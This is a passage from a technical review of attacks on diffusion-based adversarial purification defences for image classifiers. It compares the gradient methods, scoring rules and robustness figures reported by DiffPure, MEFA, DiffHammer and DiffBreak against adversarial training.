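| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ1 12 | ℓ2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
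| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| Retrained purifier | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The retrained purifier gains 5.5 points at ℓ∞ 8/255, with a spread of about two points in each figure. Its gain over the original 100-step stochastic DiffPure, at 45.83%, is less than two points, so its main advantage is speed. Retraining also reduces the independence from particular attacks that purifiers are supposed to have, though training on ℓ∞ perturbations did help against the other two budgets.

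In these results, DiffPure falls 28 points behind adversarial training on the attack type used in that training, but it remains far ahead on the two unseen types. The original argument that purification protects against many kinds of attack still holds under exact gradients, but at a much lower level of robustness.

### Separating the attack from the scoring

Du and colleagues introduced MEFA, the Memory-Efficient Full-gradient Attack, to test purifiers that take many random steps, including energy-based ones, which can take many more steps than DiffPure. The attack runs PGD with exact gradients for 100 iterations, using 20 purifications per gradient. They ran it on 510 CIFAR-10 images with a WideResNet-28-10. Its main addition to the attack in *ADBM* is a separate scoring stage.

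The attack saves its adversarial images, and a second program purifies them again with fresh noise. The evaluator can therefore change the number of purifications without repeating the attack, which took nine days for DiffPure. Du and colleagues score each image with a single purification and also with the classifier's output averaged over 50. In a test on 60 images, three repeated trials varied by 5.36 points with one purification and by 1.67 with 50.

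| Purifier | Budget | Clean, 1 run | Robust, 1 run | Clean, 50 runs | Robust, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 88.82% | 43.53% | 93.33% | 41.76% |
| DiffPure | ℓ2 0.5 | 90.79% | 70.00% | 94.62% | 77.65% |
| DDPM purifier | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 82.55% | 41.56% | 90.79% | 35.48% |
| DDPM purifier | ℓ2 0.5 | 82.74% | 64.71% | 89.81% | 68.23% |

Averaging lowers robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ budget and raises it under ℓ2. If an adversarial image fools the defence in 70% of single runs, the average over 50 runs will usually be wrong, and the defender loses the 30% chance of a correct answer that a single run gives. If the image fools only 30% of runs, the average will usually be right. The weaker ℓ2 attack probably produces more images of this second kind. Averaging also changes the defence being tested, since the original DiffPure purifies each image only once.

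Du and colleagues then ran DiffAttack and scored its images in the same way. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 55.49% with one purification and 61.57% with 50, compared with the 46.88% that Kang and colleagues had reported. The DDPM purifier's was 64.70% with one and 67.65% with 50, compared with the reported 54.69%. The rise with averaging suggests that many of DiffAttack's images fool the purifier only occasionally. Scoring during the attack, as AutoAttack does, would count such images as successful attacks. This may also explain DiffAttack's unusually low ℓ2 figures.

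They also dispute that DiffAttack uses full gradients. By their reading of its code, the attack on DiffPure still relies on the adjoint method. If so, the 46.88% was not measured with exact gradients. Their case is weaker for the DDPM purifier, because the code they print multiplies the incoming gradient by a step's output and differentiates the product, which is the standard way to apply the chain rule exactly. Adding a second loss changes what the attacker maximises, but the gradient of the combined loss can still be exact. Kassis and colleagues later reran DiffAttack with corrected gradients.

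MEFA tested its own version of AutoAttack's improved PGD, which adapts its step size and keeps the image with the highest loss. This attack left DiffPure at 45.69% with one purification and 42.75% with 50. Ordinary PGD was only slightly stronger, so the adaptive step size does not seem to be why AutoAttack is weak against purifiers.

On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with single purification kept 24% robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 and 33% with a WideResNet-50-2. The evaluation used only 100 images and 50 iterations, so these figures are consistent with DiffAttack's 28.13% and 31.25%.

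### An energy-based purifier with 1,500 steps

The energy-based purifier of Hill and colleagues has the largest drop in the MEFA evaluation. Mitch Hill, who led the work on that defence, also worked on MEFA. The purifier's original evaluation used BPDA with the identity function. Exact gradients would not have helped against the original network, even with checkpointing.

Each step of the purifier subtracts (τ²/2)∇U(x) from the image and adds noise, so its derivative is

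I − (τ²/2) ∇²U(x)

where I is the identity matrix. The energy network U used leaky ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines. Its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the derivative of every step is therefore just I. The exact gradient through all 1,500 steps is then the same as the identity approximation. It is correct at each point but ignores how the purifier responds when an image crosses from one linear piece of the network to the next. This is a form of shattered gradient that no amount of memory can fix.

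Du and colleagues trained a new energy network with a smooth activation function. Averaged over 50 purifications, its clean accuracy was 84.51%, close to the original's 84.12%. Switching the attack from BPDA to exact gradients lowered its robust accuracy from 49.80% to 6.08% at ℓ∞ 8/255, and from 73.13% to 41.76% at ℓ2 0.5.

The 6.08% applies only to the smooth network. The original probably has similar weaknesses, because the two purifiers have the same design and similar accuracy. A more direct test would be to check whether the smooth network's adversarial images also fool the original. The result also weakens the case for DiffAttack's extra loss, since an ordinary classification loss gave a very effective gradient through a chain 15 times as long as DiffPure's.

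Du and colleagues also tried purifiers trained on other datasets. A DDPM purifier trained on food photographs kept 82.75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 7.65% robust accuracy, so a purifier can reconstruct clean images well enough for classification and still offer almost no protection against an attack. One trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures, reached 37.89% robust accuracy, similar to a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

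### Which figures are comparable

The three evaluations use the same number of purifications per gradient but differ in most other respects. The last row gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255.

| | DiffAttack | ADBM evaluation | MEFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Disputed: checkpointed or adjoint | Exact | Exact |
| Loss | Classification and path deviation | Classification | Classification |
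| Purifications per gradient | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Iterations | 100 for each of two losses | 200 | 100 |
| Classifier | WideResNet-28-10 or 70-16 | WideResNet-70-16 | WideResNet-28-10 |
| Scoring | Apparently during the attack | Apparently one purification | One purification or the average of 50 |
| Robust accuracy | 46.88% or 45.31% | 45.83% | 43.53% or 41.76% |

The fairest comparison is between the 45.83% in *ADBM* and MEFA's 43.53%. Both come from exact gradients and, apparently, a single purification. With about 500 images each, the 2.3-point gap is within sampling error. Lee and Kim's 46.84% is also close to MEFA's figure for the same classifier, which suggests that their 20-step surrogate was already a good attack on DiffPure.

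The size of the WideResNet seems to matter little. In *ADBM*, the five-step DiffPure kept 42.2% with the larger network and 42.4% with the smaller one. With a vision transformer, it kept only 25.0%, so a figure for DiffPure means little unless the classifier is named.

When Du and colleagues scored DiffAttack's adversarial images with fresh noise, robust accuracy was nine to 15 points higher than the published result. That difference is several times the gap between the two evaluations with exact gradients, so the similarity between DiffAttack's published figures and the others is misleading.

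## DiffHammer and the question of how often an attacker may try

An adversarial image can fool a randomized purifier in some runs and fail in others, so whether it counts as a successful attack depends on how many times the attacker may submit it. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) allowed ten submissions. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, it reports that DiffPure classified 22.66% of images correctly in all ten runs. DiffPure's average accuracy over the same runs was 42.54%, so the scoring rule accounts for a difference of about 20 points.

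### What a single run leaves out

Let p be the probability that one purification of an adversarial image leads to a wrong label. If an evaluator purifies every image once and reports the share of correct labels, the expected result is the average of 1 − p over all images. With 512 images, the purifier's randomness adds a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. Kassis and colleagues call this single-run test "statistically invalid", which is too strong if the evaluator only wants the average.

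But the average does not show how p varies between images. Suppose one defence has a 40% chance of mislabelling each image on each run, while another always mislabels the same 40% of images and always gets the rest right. Both score about 60% in a single-run test. If the attacker may submit each image ten times, the first defence labels only 0.6% of images correctly on all ten attempts (0.6¹⁰), while the second still does so for 60%. If the defender instead purifies each image eleven times and takes a majority vote, the first defence's accuracy rises to 75% and the second's stays at 60%.

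Under DiffHammer, 46.3% of the images fooled DiffPure in some of the ten runs but not all.

### The scoring rules

Let A_ij be 1 if run i mislabels image j and 0 otherwise, with N runs per image and S images. Wang and colleagues report two figures:

average robustness = 1 − (1/NS) · Σ_j Σ_i A_ij

worst-case robustness = 1 − (1/S) · Σ_j max_i A_ij

The average counts every failed run equally. The worst case counts an image as lost if any of its N runs fails. The table shows the probability that an image counts as a success for the attacker under each rule, assuming independent runs.

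| Scoring rule | p = 0.01 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, or the average over many | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Any failure in 10 runs | 0.10 | 0.89 | almost 1 |
| Any failure in 20 runs | 0.18 | 0.99 | almost 1 |
| Majority of 11 runs wrong | almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.92 |

If each run fails independently with probability p = 0.2, all ten runs are correct with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, so at least one fails with probability 0.89. A majority vote over eleven runs fails only if at least six are wrong, which happens with probability 0.012.

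Like the averaging in the MEFA evaluation, a majority vote helps the defender when p is below one half and hurts when p is above it.

Liu and colleagues also used 20 runs in their repaired AutoAttack, but they used them to compare candidate images by accuracy rather than to count an image as lost after one failure.

Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of robustness to M submissions exists only if the number of test runs, N, is at least M. When N equals M, the estimate is 100% if every run was correct and 0% otherwise. An evaluator with a single run has to extrapolate, and the standard maximum-likelihood estimate is 100% after a correct label and 0% after a wrong one. For an image that is misclassified with probability p = 0.2 on each run, this estimate averages 80%, while the true probability that ten submissions are all classified correctly is 11%.

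DiffHammer uses DiffPure as an example, reporting that a single run overestimated its robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 points. However, the paper gives 41.7% as the single-run estimate and 59.6% as the true value, which would make the estimate too low. The paper probably added the difference instead of subtracting it. Subtraction gives 23.8%, close to the 22.66% in its main results.

### When gradients from different runs conflict

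Wang and colleagues argue that EOT's averaged gradient works badly when different runs need different perturbations, a problem they call the gradient dilemma. To make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, for example, an attacker could push the image towards any of several breeds. If the noise leaves two runs closer to different breeds, their gradients point in different directions and partly cancel.

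Their theorem considers two groups of purifications, A and B, which make up shares P(A) and P(B) of all runs. Each group has a loss, L_A or L_B, that peaks at its own best perturbation, r_A or r_B, and falls at least quadratically away from it. If

‖r_A − r_B‖² ≥ 8 · max( P(A)·L_A(r_A), P(B)·L_B(r_B) ) / m

where m measures how sharply the weighted losses fall, then no perturbation achieves a higher combined loss than the better of the two attacks on a single group.

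The theorem relies on a loss that can fall without limit in the group the attacker neglects, whereas the probability of misclassification cannot fall below zero. A perturbation that maximised the average probability of misclassification would therefore always do at least as well, on average, as one aimed at a single group. So the difficulty comes from the loss that attackers average and from following its gradient step by step, not from averaging over runs in itself.

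DiffHammer tries to find the largest set of runs that one perturbation can fool together, and it concentrates on those. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Purify the current image ten times. For each run, record the loss L_i and its gradient g_i at the purified image, which requires backpropagation only through the classifier.
2. Search for one small change Δ to the purified images that would make as many runs as possible fail, using the linear estimate L_i + Δ · g_i for each run's new loss.
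3. Convert each estimated loss into a weight q_i between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that this run belongs to the vulnerable set.
4. Average the gradients g_i using these weights, and backpropagate the result through one purification to reach the input image.
5. Mix this gradient with the one from the previous iteration, and give it to a standard attack such as AutoAttack's version of PGD.

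Steps 2 and 3 need no further network calls. The procedure is a form of expectation maximisation, which alternates between guessing which group each item belongs to and optimising for that guess. If one perturbation can fool every run, all the weights approach 1 and the method becomes ordinary EOT.

Step 4 saves the most time. Write J_i for the matrix of derivatives of purification i. The exact weighted gradient is Σ q_i J_iᵀ g_i, which takes ten backward passes through the purifier. DiffHammer approximates it as

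Ĵᵀ · Σ q_i g_i

where Ĵ belongs to a single representative run. Wang and colleagues call this gradient grafting. They choose the run whose own one-step perturbation would, by the same linear estimate, do the most damage to the others.

Grafting weakens the attack only slightly. Running all ten backward passes lowered DiffPure's average robustness by a further 3.52 points but took about ten times as long. Leaving out the purifier's derivative altogether, as BPDA does, raised average robustness by 27.44 points. The purifier's derivative is therefore essential, but one run's derivative seems to be a fair substitute for another's.

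### Scoring during the attack

The ten purifications at the start of an iteration also test the image from the previous iteration. They use new noise, so the attacker has not fitted the image to it, and the test needs no extra purifications. DiffHammer uses these tests to record a score at every iteration.

As printed, the algorithm works on one image at a time and returns the image's lowest score from any iteration, which biases the result downward. If the attack never improves on an image and p stays at 0.2, the chance that at least five of ten runs fail is 3% in a single iteration but 81% in at least one of 50 iterations. The lowest recorded average would then usually be 50% or less, although the true figure is 80%.

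The effect on worst-case robustness is even larger. An image counts as a failure if any of ten runs fails at any iteration, so over 150 iterations the purifier may have to succeed in all 1,500 runs. This corresponds to an attacker who submits every intermediate image ten times. If the published code follows the printed algorithm, the results overstate the risk from ten submissions of one finished image. Du and colleagues later avoided this bias by scoring the final image separately with fresh noise.

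### What DiffHammer measured

Wang and colleagues tested DiffPure, the guided purifier GDMP, and likelihood maximisation (LM), which adjusts the image itself to make it more probable under a diffusion model. They used 512 CIFAR-10 images and a WideResNet-70-16. Each attack ran for up to 150 iterations, in three restarts of 50. The table gives average robustness followed by worst-case robustness over ten runs, at ℓ∞ 8/255.

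| Attack | DiffPure | GDMP | LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% / 76.56% | 93.26% / 83.79% | 87.77% / 74.61% |
| BPDA | 70.74% / 36.72% | 80.57% / 51.95% | 55.27% / 27.54% |
| DiffAttack (AutoAttack for LM) | 57.60% / 33.79% | 52.83% / 37.70% | 32.56% / 17.97% |
| PGD | 52.73% / 31.05% | 49.41% / 36.91% | 17.99% / 9.38% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% / 22.66% | 41.64% / 27.54% | 16.15% / 8.01% |

DiffHammer was the strongest attack on all three purifiers, although its lead over PGD against LM was small. It also needed few iterations. Against DiffPure, it came within 10% of the best attack's effect on average robustness after 20 iterations, while PGD did not get that close in 150. The differences between attacks were smaller under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's average robustness to 74.49% and PGD reduced it to 78.38%. But worst-case robustness under that budget was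 only 41.41%.

It is less clear that selecting vulnerable runs explains the improvement. Wang and colleagues did not test DiffHammer with all runs weighted equally and everything else unchanged. Two attacks borrowed from research on transferring adversarial examples between models left DiffPure with averages of 45.64% and 45.04%. Neither attack selects runs, yet both closed most of the gap between PGD and DiffHammer.

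Longer attacks with plain averaging also do nearly as well. In the *ADBM* and MEFA evaluations, PGD with exact gradients left DiffPure's robust accuracy only about one to three points above its average under DiffHammer. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues tested DiffPure with 20 denoising steps instead of 100 and used a ten-step surrogate to compute its gradients. Kassis and colleagues dispute the accuracy of those gradients. Still, DiffHammer's main practical advantage may be that it needs fewer iterations.

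On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, DiffHammer's advantage was larger. At 4/255, DiffPure's average robustness was 38.36% under DiffHammer and 54.30% under PGD. Wang and colleagues attribute this to greater disagreement between runs on more complex images. Worst-case robustness was only about seven points below the average under either attack, so most images fooled DiffPure in every run or in none. These figures do not by themselves suggest unusually strong disagreement, although runs can produce the same label while their gradients conflict.

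DiffHammer also tests purifiers in front of two adversarially trained classifiers. One had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own. With DiffPure in front, its average robust accuracy fell to 53.65% and its worst-case robust accuracy to 35.55%. All the attacks gave similar results on this combination. Lee and Kim had already found that purification usually harms a robust classifier. The loss is larger when the attacker can make repeated submissions.

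### When an attacker can try again

The argument for worst-case scoring comes from *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. It considers an attacker who submits the same adversarial image until the classifier gets it wrong, which requires seeing only the predicted label. Resubmitting does not help against a deterministic classifier, because it gives the same answer every time. But if a random classifier gets the image wrong with probability p on each attempt, it survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. On average, the attacker succeeds after 1/p attempts, which is five for p = 0.2 and 100 for p = 0.01. The paper calls this extra vulnerability the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

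This threat is realistic where attempts take little effort and the system keeps no record of failures. Kassis and colleagues mention spam, phishing and the detection of child sexual abuse material. A spammer can send the same message thousands of times and benefits from each copy that gets through.

Spam filtering has also served as a test case for randomised defences. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) proposed randomising both the training and the use of a model, and reported better robustness on spam and intrusion data. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an attacker who sends each probe to a randomised defender several times and discards those that get inconsistent answers. This raised the paper's measure of attack success by 16.7%.

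A login system can limit attempts, and Wang and colleagues give the example of face recognition that allows five. An image with p = 0.2 would succeed at least once in five attempts with probability 0.67, so a lockout reduces the risk but leaves much of it. However, DiffHammer counts any wrong label as a success, while an intruder has to pass as an authorised person, so its figures probably overstate the risk to a login system with many users. This doesn't apply to a spam filter, which has only two labels, because any spam message it mislabels gets through.

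Majority voting makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed, but they can still work. For an image with p = 0.2, an eleven-run vote fails at least once in ten submissions with probability 0.11, compared with 0.89 without voting. With p = 0.45, the probability is 0.99 even with voting, because each vote still fails more than a third of the time. *Randomness in ML Defenses* found the same pattern in a classifier that has no purifier and votes over 100 noisy copies of each image. The classifier's accuracy kept falling as the number of attempts grew.

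Voting also helps only if the random step that causes the errors is repeated for each vote. Wang and colleagues attacked DiffSmooth, a defence that purifies an image in one step and then takes a vote. Under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, its average robustness was 63.18%, but its worst-case robustness was 42.58%. As they describe it, each vote adds different noise to the same purified image, so if the purification goes wrong, all the votes start from the same bad image.

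A defender could instead use the same noise for every input, which *Randomness in ML Defenses* recommends where possible. Submitting the same image again would then not help the attacker. In the paper's test of DiffPure with AutoAttack's version of PGD, robust accuracy was 67% with fixed noise, 83% when the defence alternated between two noise patterns, and 88% with fresh noise. Fixing the noise lowered measured robustness by 21 points, although the other defences in the paper lost little or nothing. The true loss for DiffPure may be smaller, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of random purifiers.

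### Does worst-case scoring punish all randomness?

In their conference slides, Kassis and colleagues object that worst-case scoring understates robustness. Suppose a defence has a 1% chance of misclassifying each image on any given run. Its worst-case robustness is 90% over ten runs, 37% over 100 and almost zero over 1,000. A deterministic classifier that is right on 60% of images scores 60% however many runs there are. With enough runs, worst-case scoring will rank any classifier that is always right on some images above a random one that occasionally fails on every image.

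That ranking is correct for an attacker with unlimited attempts, who needs only one success per image, but misleading for a system that processes each image once, such as one that photographs a scene and acts on the result immediately.

The rule also counts ordinary mistakes as if the attacker had caused them. Without any attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 90.98% on average to 76.56% when each image is scored by its worst of ten runs. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it falls from 53.18% to 26.52%, so almost three quarters of the unaltered images are misclassified at least once. A worst-case result under attack should therefore appear beside a clean result from the same number of runs.

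An evaluator with a separate scoring stage like MEFA's can report how p varies across the images instead of committing to one rule. Others can then use the same data to work out robustness for five attempts, a thousand attempts or a majority vote.

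## DiffBreak: corrected gradients, majority votes and a different budget

Kassis and colleagues presented *DiffBreak* at NeurIPS in 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They argue that diffusion-based purification is vulnerable in principle, and that faulty gradients and lenient scoring had hidden this. In their tests on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 17% and 48%, depending mostly on the scoring rule. A new attack that isn't bound by the usual budgets reduced it to about 3%.

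### What the theorem proves

Theorem 3.1 in *DiffBreak* concerns an ordinary gradient attack with EOT. Let Q(x) be the probability that the whole defence mislabels the image x, taken over the purifier's random draws. Each run of the purifier follows a path τ of intermediate images and ends in a purified image x̂, so

Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong | x̂) · p(τ | x) dτ

where p(τ | x) is the probability density of the path and P(wrong | x̂) is the total probability the classifier assigns to wrong labels. The attacker wants the gradient of Q with respect to the pixels of x. One way to write it is to differentiate the density of the paths:

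∇Q = ∫ P(wrong | x̂) · ∇ₓ p(τ | x) dτ

In this expression, the classifier's output is only a constant weight on each path. The attacker increases Q by making paths that end in mislabelled images more likely. Alternatively, one can fix the random draws z and treat the purified image as a function G(x, z) of the input:

∇Q = E_z[ ∇ₓ P(wrong | G(x, z)) ]

An attacker computes this by backpropagating through the purifier and averaging over runs. The two expressions are equal, so the two attacks are equivalent, as Kassis and colleagues note in their slides. They conclude that an ordinary attack targets the diffusion model rather than the classifier and makes the purifier generate adversarial images.

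The equality is correct, but it holds for any smooth random step in front of a classifier. The same derivation applies to a defence that only adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 before classification, although it has no diffusion model to target. If the classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a clean image, one can prove that no perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1 raises that share above about 2.7%. Since the theorem also applies to this provably resistant defence, it cannot by itself show that DiffPure is vulnerable.

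The derivation also doesn't depend on errors in the score network. It would hold even if the score were perfect, so it cannot show that attackers exploit the network's mistakes. Kassis and colleagues write the network's weights with a subscript for the attacked image and describe the attack as optimising those weights, but the weights stay fixed and only the network's inputs change.

The theorem is a useful argument against treating the purifier as a fixed filter. An exact gradient includes the purifier's response to each change in the input, so an attacker can exploit any errors in the score network. But the theorem doesn't give a success rate or a perturbation size at which the defence fails, so the evidence that it is vulnerable has to come from the experiments.

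The experiments confirm that the purifier's response matters. Under majority voting over ten runs, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 72.27% against BPDA, which ignores that response, and 39.45% against exact gradients. However, as the two-pixel example showed, BPDA would also be the weaker attack on a purifier with a perfect score. The classifier matters too, since in *ADBM* a five-step DiffPure was much less robust with a vision transformer than with a WideResNet.

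A more direct test would run an unrelated classifier on the purified adversarial images. If the attack had made the purifier turn a cat into a dog, the unrelated classifier should also label the image a dog. If it still labeled the image a cat, the weakness would lie mainly in the original classifier.

### DiffPure's scores under different rules

Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure with AutoAttack, using exact gradients from their corrected code, DiffGrad. They used 256 test images and reported no error bars because repeating the attacks would have taken too much computation. The last column below gives the standard error from the choice of images alone.

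| Scoring rule | Classifier | Attack steps | Purifications per gradient | Robust accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | WideResNet-28-10 | 10 | 128 | 48.05% | 3.1 points |
| Any failure in 20 runs | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 | 10 | 30.86% | 2.9 points |
| Any failure in ten runs | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | 10 | 17.19% | 2.4 points |
| Majority of ten runs | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | 10 | 39.45% | 3.1 points |
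| Majority of 128 runs | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | 128 | 47.72% | 3.1 points |

The single-run result of 48.05% is higher than the 43% to 47% reported by Lee and Kim, *ADBM* and MEFA. But the new attack took only ten steps with 128 purifications per gradient, or 1,280 purifications per run, compared with 4,000 in *ADBM*. Averaging each gradient over more purifications seems to reduce the number of steps an attack needs without making it much more successful.

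Under the 20-run rule, Kassis and colleagues purified each finished image 20 times and counted the attack as successful if any run produced a wrong label. The larger WideResNet-70-16 scored 35.16%, so classifier size again made little difference.

The worst-case figure of 17.19% comes from a much harder test than ten submissions of a finished image. The attack tests ten purifications at every step and stops at the first failure, so over 100 steps DiffPure may have to be right 1,000 times. The scoring in DiffHammer had the same problem. The clean accuracy listed beside this result, 89.06%, comes from a single run per image. Wang and colleagues' clean figure for ten runs was 76.56%, so some of the apparent damage comes from mistakes DiffPure makes without any attack.

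Some images seem to resist the attack. Worst-case robustness was practically unchanged, at 17.58%, with 128 runs per step instead of ten, even though each image now had to be classified correctly on every one of up to 12,800 purifications. Under this attack, DiffPure labels about one image in six correctly on almost every run.

### Voting as a defence

Kassis and colleagues propose replacing DiffPure's single purification with a majority vote over several runs. A graphics card can process the runs in parallel, so adding a few causes little delay. On an NVIDIA A100, purifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 5.29 seconds with one run, 6.54 seconds with ten and 26.53 seconds with 128. Clean accuracy rises from 89.06% with one run to 91.02% with ten and 92.19% with 128. They recommend ten runs for ordinary use and 64 to 128 where security matters more than speed.

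Robust accuracy rose from 39.45% to 47.72% when the vote grew from ten runs to 128, although the attacker also averaged each gradient over 128 runs. Kassis and colleagues credit the larger vote. The scoring may explain part of the rise, because the attack stops as soon as it wins a vote. For example, a perturbation that fools 30% of runs has about a 5% chance of winning a ten-run vote, if a win takes at least six wrong labels. If the attack holds a new vote at each of 100 steps, it will almost certainly win at least one, even if it never improves the perturbation. With 128 runs per vote, winning by luck is practically impossible.

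For that reason, 47.72% is probably the better estimate of how many images survive under a large vote. The conference slides nevertheless give 39.45% as the upper limit for majority voting. In the MEFA evaluation, which scored finished images with fresh noise, DiffPure's robust accuracy averaged 41.76% over 50 runs. That is six points below 47.72%, but the difference is less than twice its standard error, and the two evaluations used different classifiers.

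ImageNet results are lower. At 4/255 with a WideResNet-50-2, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 12.11% in the worst of eight runs and 29.69% under a majority vote of eight, with standard errors of about two and three points respectively. The majority-vote result is close to the 31.25% that Kang and colleagues had already measured with this classifier. Voting is also slower, since eight purifications in parallel take about 25 seconds and a single one takes about seven.

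### How much the corrected gradients changed

Kassis and colleagues attribute much of the earlier robustness to faulty gradients. Their comparison with Liu and colleagues, who also used exact gradients, supports this less than it appears to. Kassis and colleagues measured a single-run score for DiffPure 14 points below the 62.11% that Liu and colleagues had measured with AutoAttack, and they take the gap as confirmation of errors in the earlier gradient code. But the 62.11% came from the unmodified AutoAttack, which counts an attack as successful after one misclassification, even if it happened by chance. Liu and colleagues had already lowered DiffPure's score to 48.93% with their own code, using PGD with 200 steps.

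The two figures compared under the 20-run rule may also have been scored differently. Kassis and colleagues report a drop of 25 points, from Liu and colleagues' 56.25% to 30.86%. They say that both figures count one failure in 20 runs against the defence, but Liu and colleagues used the 20 runs to choose the candidate image with the lowest accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' PGD test, worst-case scoring over ten runs gave a result 22 points below the average, so a difference in scoring could account for most of the 25 points.

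Kassis and colleagues also reran DiffAttack and DiffHammer with DiffGrad and scored them by the worst of ten runs, as Wang and colleagues had done. These reruns are much better evidence. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy with a WideResNet-70-16 at ℓ∞ 8/255.

| Attack | Worst case, Wang and colleagues | Worst case, DiffGrad | Majority of ten, DiffGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient attack | 31.05% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
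| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |

Worst-case robustness fell by 12 to 18 points. Wang and colleagues had tested a version of DiffPure with 20 denoising steps, while Kassis and colleagues used 100. More steps normally make this purifier more robust, so the extra steps should have made the new attacks less successful. The corrected gradients are a likely reason for the drop, although the plain attack also changed from PGD to AutoAttack.

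For the plain attack, Kassis and colleagues list 36.91% as Wang and colleagues' result. In the original results, 36.91% is the figure for the guided purifier GDMP, and DiffPure's is 31.05%. Kassis and colleagues seem to have swapped the two, which makes the improvement on DiffPure look about six points larger than it was.

### Whether DiffAttack and DiffHammer still help

Kassis and colleagues object to Wang and colleagues' selective attack, arguing that there is no fixed group of vulnerable runs because a perturbation can change where each run ends. They also expect DiffAttack's extra loss to be unnecessary and possibly harmful, because an ordinary classification loss already moves the purifier's outputs towards mislabelled images.

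Their theorem gives the gradient of the misclassification probability at the current image, but an attack that follows this gradient for 100 steps can still end at a poor local maximum. A different loss or a different weighting of the runs might lead to a better perturbation, and only a comparison of attacks can show whether it does.

Under majority voting, the additions made little or no difference to DiffPure's robustness. DiffAttack's result was identical to the plain attack's, and DiffHammer's was lower by three images out of 256. On ImageNet with the transformer DeiT-S, DiffAttack was weaker than the plain attack, leaving 42.21% robust accuracy compared with 32.81%. These results support the view that DiffAttack's extra loss doesn't help once the gradients are correct.

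The evidence against DiffHammer is weaker. It reduces DiffPure's worst-case robustness to 10.16%, seven points below the plain attack's 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference to noise because predictions vary so much between runs. But 44 images survived the plain attack and only 26 survived DiffHammer. Even if no image survived both, the assumption most favourable to their explanation, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 4% of the time, and any overlap would make it less likely. By contrast, they accept DiffAttack's deficit on ImageNet as evidence against it, although that gap is no more statistically significant.

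So DiffHammer's selection of runs may help an attacker who needs only one failure. But against the purifier GDMP, DiffHammer was no better than the plain attack in the worst case and almost nine points weaker under majority voting.

### The current gap to adversarial training

The table compares the new majority-vote results on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 with the leading entries on RobustBench as of April 2026.

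| Defence | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, highest-ranked entry | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Adversarial training, best with this standard network | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adversarial training, best with this standard network | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| DiffPure, majority of ten | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.02% | 39.45% |
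| DiffPure, majority of 128 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19% | 47.72% |

With the same type of network, DiffPure trails adversarial training by 31 points under the ten-run vote and by 23 points under the 128-run vote. Sampling error in 256 images is far too small to explain either gap. DiffPure also no longer has an advantage on clean images, and it takes seconds per image, while an adversarially trained network needs a single pass. The classifier that DiffPure appeared to beat by five points in 2022 now ranks 19th on RobustBench, with 63.38% robust accuracy.

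The leaderboard's figures are also upper bounds, since stronger attacks could lower them. RobustBench lists each entry's AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy known from any evaluation. One modified version of the leading network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack using BPDA lowered it to 73.10%. Corrections of this size would not change the comparison with DiffPure.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the paper behind the highest-ranked entry, examines how adversarial training improves with larger networks, more data and better synthetic images. It predicts that robust accuracy will grow slowly and level off at about 90%. The highest-ranked network was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, while the entry with the standard WideResNet-70-16, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used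 50 million. At this budget, diffusion models have so far been more useful for generating training images than for purifying inputs.

This comparison favours adversarial training because these classifiers were trained against this kind of perturbation. In *ADBM*, DiffPure was far more robust than such a classifier to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations. Protection against attacks outside the perturbation budget used in training remained the best argument for purification, and the last attack in *DiffBreak* challenges it.

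### A budget based on perception

Real attackers do not have to keep within budgets such as ℓ∞ 8/255, which are convenient for mathematics and for comparing defences. A more practical limit is that a person should not notice the change. Kassis and colleagues therefore replaced the norm with LPIPS, a distance that compares how an image-recognition network responds to two images and tends to match human judgements of similarity better than pixel-by-pixel distances do. They limited the LPIPS distance to 0.05 and set no fixed cap on how far an individual pixel could move.

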